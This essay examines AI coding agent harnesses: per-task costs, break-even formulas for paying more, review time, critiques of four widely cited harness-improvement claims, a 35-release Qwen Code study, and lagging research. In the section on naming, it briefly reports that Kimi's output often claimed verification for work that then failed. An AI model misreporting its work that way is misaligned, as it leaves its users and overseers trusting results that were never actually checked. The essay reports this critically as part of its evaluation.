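Pi's reported costs are too low because imec left out runs in which an agent repeated the same text until a four-hour limit stopped it. imec expected the fault to be fixed. With GLM, a four-hour run costs about $73, rather than imec's figure of $45. The lower figure may be more useful for judging what Pi can do once the fault is fixed, but a customer using the tested version would have paid the higher one.

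During the tests, an update to Claude Code, version 2.1.233, cut the share of input that came from the cache from 97% to 30%. imec traced the drop to text that kept changing at the start of the context. The drop slowed imec's runs. For a customer who pays by the token and gets a 90% discount on cached input, it would make the same amount of input almost six times as expensive.

### When a higher price is worth paying

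Cost per solved task has a weakness of its own. It treats a failure as if it cost only the agent's fee, when somebody may also have to find the error, repair the damage and do the job by hand. Let *c* be the agent's cost per task, *v* the cost of a person's review, *p* the pass rate and *L* the average loss from a failure. The expected cost of a task is then

$$c + v + (1-p)L$$

If system B has a higher pass rate than system A, it is the better choice when

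$$L > \frac{(c_B - c_A) + (v_B - v_A)}{p_B - p_A}$$

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts at an average of 1.95 yuan per attempt, and OpenCode with the same model solved 36 of 90 at 0.54 yuan. If reviewing takes equally long for both, they break even when each failed attempt causes a loss of 1.41 / 0.056, or about 25 yuan. That is less than $4, the price of a few minutes of a programmer's time, so Claude Code could be the better buy even though it costs three times as much per solved task.

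All of this depends on whether the lead is real, and the study found no detectable gain in pass rate from the extra spending. If Claude Code's true advantage is one point instead of 5.6, the break-even loss rises to 141 yuan, or about $20. If there is no advantage, no loss is large enough to justify the higher price. When failures are expensive, more test runs may be a better use of money than a careful comparison of token prices.

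The value of *L* varies far more than the price of an agent. A failed draft of an internal script may waste ten minutes of someone's time. A wrong change to a payment system can cost thousands of dollars, particularly if the reviewer misses it. When failures are easy to detect, the cheaper agent has another advantage, because a user can run GPT-6 Astra four times in Pi for the price of one run in DeepSeek Harness. As with outer loops, extra attempts help only if the agent doesn't keep making the same mistake.

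Human review can cost more than everything else. At $100 an hour, a change that takes three minutes longer to read adds $5, which is more than the entire fee for using GPT-6 Astra on a task in Pi. Few benchmarks measure how long people take to check the result.

### Waiting time and usable code

Pass rates also don't measure how long people wait. In Arjmandi's tests with Claude Opus 4.8, the median completed run took 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 seconds in deepagents, although the pass rates were almost equal. A developer watching the agent has to sit through the extra three and a half minutes or so, but one doing something else may hardly notice.

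A benchmark with a time limit can count a task as solved before the agent has finished working on it. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded the code written by then. In deepagents, 32 of 160 runs with Opus reached the limit, and 11 of those passed. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, and 65 of them counted as solved. The code was correct, but the agent was still working, and in ordinary use the developer would still be waiting, with no hidden tests to show that the job was done.

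A project may reject code that passes its tests. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

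At $100 an hour, those 26 minutes come to about $43 for a change that a benchmark would count as solved. The estimate is rough because it rests on four changes and comes from METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers. The two projects have unusually strict standards, and the model dates from early 2025, so current agents may need much less correction. A team can get a better figure for *v* by recording how long its own reviewers spend on each change before they accept it.

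## How fast claims about agent tools run ahead of the evidence

A name for a new way of using agents can spread in days, but it takes months to find out what an agent costs and how much correction its work needs. "Harness engineering" and "loop engineering" are recent enough that each stage can be dated, from the first prominent use of the phrase to the first controlled study. Most of the later dates for loop engineering come from *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* (Stetskov, 2026), a newsletter essay about fashions in the software industry.

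| Stage | Harness engineering | Loop engineering |
|---|---|---|
| First prominent use | 5 February 2026, Hashimoto's post | 7 June 2026, Osmani's essay |
| First major headline | 11 February, OpenAI's own article (6 days) | By 21 June, Business Insider (at most 14 days) |
| First paid course | No dated course known; a book no earlier than March | By August, on Udemy (8 to 12 weeks) |
| First controlled study | February, METR's test of finished harnesses (same month); May, Zhang and colleagues' test of harness features (12 to 16 weeks) | None at equal spending by 5 December (26 weeks so far) |

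The press picked up loop engineering within two weeks, and course sellers followed after two to three months. Nearly six months on, there is still no controlled study of it. LoopsBench does not qualify because it let the looped agents do more work.

On 18 July, 41 days after Osmani's essay, Steinberger asked whether people were still talking about loops or had moved on to graphs. A few hours later, the engineer Hamel Husain posted "Loop Engineering Is Dead. Enter Graph Engineering." Stetskov thinks both were at least half joking. People still began publishing graph engineering roadmaps within days, and on 22 July LangChain published a retrospective on its three years of graph engineering.

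The research lag looks short for harness engineering, mainly because the practice is older than the phrase. Researchers were already comparing harnesses when Hashimoto named the work. But they compared programs such as Claude Code, while OpenAI's article was mostly about documents, linters and layers in the project itself. Jain's experiment with specifications and automatic tests was closer to OpenAI's use of the term. It used GPT-6 models, so it came months later, and it covered one task.

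### Four well-known claims

People often cite four results as evidence that the harness matters. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* reports that an agent that answers staff questions about company data went from an 80% to a 100% success rate after most of its tools were removed. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) raised one model's score from 6.7% to 68.3% by changing how it edits files. Zhang and colleagues report that Morph's WarpGrep, a helper agent that searches code for the main agent, added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro.

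| | LangChain | Vercel | Bölük | Morph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | LangChain, which sells the tool used to study the failures | Vercel, whose software the agent runs on | Bölük, who maintains a free harness | Morph, which makes WarpGrep |
| Model | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 models; the tenfold gain is Grok Code Fast 1 | Several |
| Number of tasks | 89 | 5 | 180, three runs each | Not in Zhang and colleagues' account |
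| Tuned on the scored tasks? | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it, but Bölük designed both the format and the test | Not in their account |
| Cost given? | No | Tokens and time, no prices | About $300 for the whole test | Not in their account |
| Independent repeat | None known | None known | A partial one, with no clear winner | None known |
| Does it hold up? | On this benchmark | Not as a success rate | The general point does, the new format's lead doesn't | Impossible to tell |

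Trivedy's team recorded every run, had agents look for the causes of failures, changed the harness and ran the benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it makes the final score a poor guide to performance on new tasks. Trivedy warns against changes that fit one task too closely but doesn't mention holding any tasks back for a final check. Some changes suit the benchmark better than ordinary work. One adds a warning for the model when time is running short, though Trivedy notes that real coding rarely has strict time limits. An earlier version of the harness scored 59.6% with Claude Opus 4.6, which Trivedy attributes to the team not having done the same tuning for Claude.

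The gain amounts to about 12 of the 89 tasks, so it is unlikely to be luck alone, but its source is less clear. GPT-5.2-Codex has four reasoning settings, and the final harness uses the highest for planning and checking and the second-highest for the work in between. The agent scored 63.6% with the second-highest setting throughout, but only 53.9% with the highest, because it kept running out of time. Trivedy doesn't say which setting produced the original 52.8%. If it was the highest, switching to the second-highest could account for most of the improvement.

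The nearest thing to an outside check is Arjmandi's comparison on 80 private tasks, where LangChain's deepagents did about as well as the model makers' own harnesses. This is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't test the February changes, because Arjmandi had no runs of the older version to compare.

Vercel's old agent answered four out of five queries and the new one answered all five, so the improvement in success rate comes from a single query. Two identical agents that each succeed on 90% of queries would give exactly that result about one time in five.

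The saving in time is more convincing, though one query inflates it. The average fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4, a 3.5-fold speedup, but the old agent had spent 724 seconds on the query it failed. Without that query, the speedup is 2.6-fold. The step counts are also inconsistent. Vercel reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps, or about 60 over five queries, but also that it took 100 steps on the failed query alone. The average may leave that query out.

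Accounts differ even on how many tools Vercel removed from its agent. The title of Vercel's account gives an 80% cut and the text gives a single remaining tool, but the code lists 17 old tools and 2 new ones. Zhang and colleagues give 15 old and 2 new, while ZenML's summary of the project, *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools*, gives 18 and 1. Vercel also dropped much of the prompt and its hand-written retrieval code at the same time, so the comparison can't show the effect of removing tools alone. Vercel says the simpler agent worked only because the company's data files were already well documented. The announcement of a webinar in which Vercel promotes the result and its own development kit omits this caveat.

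With Bölük's format, hashline, the model doesn't have to quote the text it wants to change. Each line comes with its number and a short code computed from its contents, so the model can ask to replace line 2 by referring to it as "2:f1". If the file has changed in the meantime, the codes no longer match and the harness rejects the edit. Bölük tested the format by planting small bugs in files from React, a widely used JavaScript library. The model was given a plain English description of each bug, usually with the name of the faulty function, so the test measures editing much more than finding bugs.

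The tenfold gain is over patch, a format designed for OpenAI's models that other models often get wrong. Grok 4 failed on 50.7% of its patch edits. But hashline only matched or beat replace, the method in Claude Code, for most models.

nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, repeated the second comparison while building another harness. Three models each attempted 20 tasks in Python, 20 in TypeScript and 20 in Rust. Adding up the scores, replace solved 143 of 180 and hashline 136. Hashline lost nine tasks in Python, tied in TypeScript and gained two in Rust. nwyin warns that the sample is small, and the hashline figures come from earlier runs. The repeat also left out patch, so nobody has checked the tenfold figure.

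In nwyin's runs, the loose matching that several harnesses use to rescue failed edits never helped. Of 20 failed edits, about 11 quoted text that wasn't in the file at all, a problem that tolerating differences in spacing can't fix.

Morph's gain of 2.1 points would be about 15 tasks if it was measured on all 731 tasks of the original SWE-bench Pro. If the agent got different results with and without WarpGrep on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so one model's gain could easily be luck. Similar gains across several models would make it more believable. Zhang and colleagues also write that adding WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and take this as a sign that the tool interacts with the model. But if every model gains between 2.1 and 2.2 points, the gap between two of them can change by only 0.1, so either the two were practically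 tied or only one of them had the tool.

Others tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the claims. By May, Zhang and colleagues had put all four claims in one table without task counts, so Vercel's result from five queries appears beside results from hundreds of tasks, and Bölük's best case is listed as a gain of "~10×" on "coding benchmarks". *"Harness Engineering" Has a Definition Problem*, an article on the programmers' site DEV Community, presents LangChain's figures under the heading "Here's the Proof" and ends by advertising a 14-chapter book on the subject. Corrections get less attention than the original claims. The thread about Bölük's post on the discussion site Hacker News, *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed*, had 533 points by the next day, while nwyin's repeat of the test had no comments on DEV Community.

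### Thirty-five releases with one model

Frequent releases also give an impression of progress. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode, 12.4 for Codex and 10 for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code over the same period. The counts seem to include test builds, since Qwen Code's 288 releases drop to a few dozen without them. Users usually blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update, so the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the harness.

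One study tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, running each twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,500 runs. The model, Qwen3-Next-80B, ran on the researchers' own server so that nobody could update it during the experiment.

Pass rates ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. One of the earliest versions, 0.0.14, had the best result. The rank correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before it, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Token use, however, showed a clear upward trend, rising 71% from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

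Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the ups and downs in pass rate come from the harness, because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of task results. That still leaves 12.3% on which the runs disagreed, which is enough to blur a comparison on 50 tasks. For a release's average over two runs, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.123}{4 \times 50}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. Thirty-five copies of a single release would typically spread over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, but a difference of a few points between two neighbours may mean nothing. The study can't rule out a slow improvement either. With 35 releases, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 before it counts as significant.

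The rise in tokens is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute it to instructions and tool descriptions that grew by about 8% and to 18% more calls per task. Input can grow with the square of the number of calls, so these two changes could multiply it by about 1.5 (1.18² × 1.08). That explains much of the rise but perhaps not all of it. Longer tool results could account for the rest.

A single update could do a lot of this. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and had the same pass rate, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. The project has more than 300 automatic tests, and the update passed them all, because none of them runs the agent on a benchmark or limits its token use. (The paper's discussion puts the same increase at 139%, which doesn't fit its own token counts. Its finer analysis of which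 parts of the harness cause trouble deserves some caution for that reason.)

These results come from one harness with one model, and the developers had aims besides fixing Python bugs. One large change let other programs read the agent's output, and another translated the interface. Later releases may also suit newer models better, and the ten-minute limit on each task may have put versions that make more calls at a disadvantage. Even with these caveats, the number of releases is not a good measure of progress. A user who kept updating Qwen Code during those months got new features but paid more, with no detectable increase in the number of tasks solved with this model.

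### Research is late too

The newest version tested in the Qwen Code study was well out of date by the time the study came out in July 2026. The paper's illustration of the agent at work uses a later version, 0.18.1. Studies of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They had a language model extract the details from each paper, then compared models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. For each paper, they measured the gap in index score between the best model tested and the best model available at the time of the test. Starace, citing an early version, describes an audit of 4,766 papers with a median gap of 10.85 points. The September revision covers 18,574 papers, and the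 researchers could read the full text of 4,766 of them.

Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the model tested and the best model was 10.45 points. That is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same index. The median gap grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

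The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The median gap is 3.52 points among the 746 scorable papers that give a date, but these may not be typical, since medical papers give dates far more often than coding papers. Under every assumption the two researchers tried, the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, and the gap widened over time.

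*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) measures the age of the models that papers study, rather than their ability. In 11,628 records, the average time from a model's release to a paper about it rose from four months (1.33 quarters) to about a year and a half (6.08 quarters).

A finding from an old model can still be true. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say which conclusions would change. But a paper about one model becomes misleading when it is treated as evidence about all of them, and they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Papers often leave out the harness too. Among full-text papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% disclose whether the model had any. A sceptic who quotes such a paper against today's agents is generalising too far, much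 as an enthusiast does by quoting Vercel's five queries.

### From word to mandate to metric to course

In Stetskov's account, a new term starts to spread when someone with an audience names a practice. Companies then turn the term into policy, which requires a number. Vendors relabel their products, and schools adopt the term last and keep it longest. None of this requires anyone to lie, because each group responds to incentives that the previous group created.

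Most of the examples concern AI use in general. In April 2025 Lütke, who soon afterwards helped popularise "context engineering", made using AI a baseline expectation at Shopify and part of performance reviews. Coinbase gave its engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and fired those who missed the deadline without a good reason. Meta made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026, then told its engineers in September that it would not judge their impact by token counts. Vibe coding means letting a model write software without looking at the code. Google added a course on it in August, six months after a trade site had declared it passé.

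Token counts are a particularly poor metric. In the Qwen Code experiment, failed tasks used an average of about 698,000 tokens and solved tasks used 259,000, so a manager who rewarded token use would, on average, have rewarded failed tasks more than solved ones.

Loop engineering has the word, the headline and the course that begin and end this cycle, but Stetskov gives no example of a company that required or measured it. The essay also treats falling out of fashion as a kind of failure, which it needn't be. One of its examples is Pinecone, which raised money at a $750 million valuation for databases that search by similarity of meaning. Two years later Pinecone was reportedly looking for a buyer, but its technique had become a standard feature of ordinary databases.

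Complaints about names in AI are much older than agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for naming parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood. He also argued that the General Problem Solver should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

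In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised technical terms whose everyday meaning suggests an ability that nobody has demonstrated, such as "curiosity" for a method of rewarding exploration. They also criticised papers that change several things at once without finding out which change produced the gain.

"Harness" and "loop" are fairly good names. They are plain words for a program around a model and a program that repeats runs, and neither suggests a mental ability. "Context anxiety" is a worse name. The DEV Community article attributes the term to Anthropic, uses it for much the same thing as context rot, and compares the model to a person in a three-hour meeting. "Verification" is the most misleading because it can lead a reader to stop checking. For example, Kimi's output often included claims of verification for work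 that then failed. If the harness gave that step a neutral label such as G0034, fewer people would trust its result without checking.

Lipton and Steinhardt's second complaint applies to LangChain's result. Trivedy describes new instructions, a reminder to check the work, a map of the folders, time warnings, a guard against repeated edits and a new reasoning setting, but gives separate scores only for the reasoning settings.

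### What practitioners find first

People who build agents can reasonably reply that they read failed runs every day and can't wait a year for a study of last year's model. They are also often right. Starace writes that by 2026 it was conventional wisdom that the choice of harness matters, and tested this under controlled conditions. Starace registered a prediction that at least one model would show a gap of at least 10 points between harnesses on GAIA's easier questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 23 points.

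Edit formats are another case. Bölük cites tests by the makers of the coding agent Aider in which changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%, while GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the same format. A benchmark from the software company JetBrains later confirmed that no single format is best for every model and use. nwyin's mixed results are more consistent with that finding than with a general advantage for hashline.

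In both cases practitioners were right that something mattered, but less reliable in predicting its effects. Starace's prediction about stronger models, for example, turned out wrong. Trivedy's team noticed that agents tend to reread their own code, decide it looks fine and stop, so the team reminded the agent to check its work before finishing. A similar reminder in openJiuwen didn't help Kimi.

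Practitioners don't have to wait for academics to test these claims, because a first check can be quick and inexpensive. If every model in Bölük's test attempted every task in all three formats, the $300 paid for 25,920 runs, at just over a cent each. LangChain could have tuned its harness on half of the 89 tasks and scored it on the other half, running each task several times to make up for the smaller sample. Vercel could have tested fifty queries instead of five. At the speeds it reports, that would have taken the old agent less than four hours and the new one little more than an hour.
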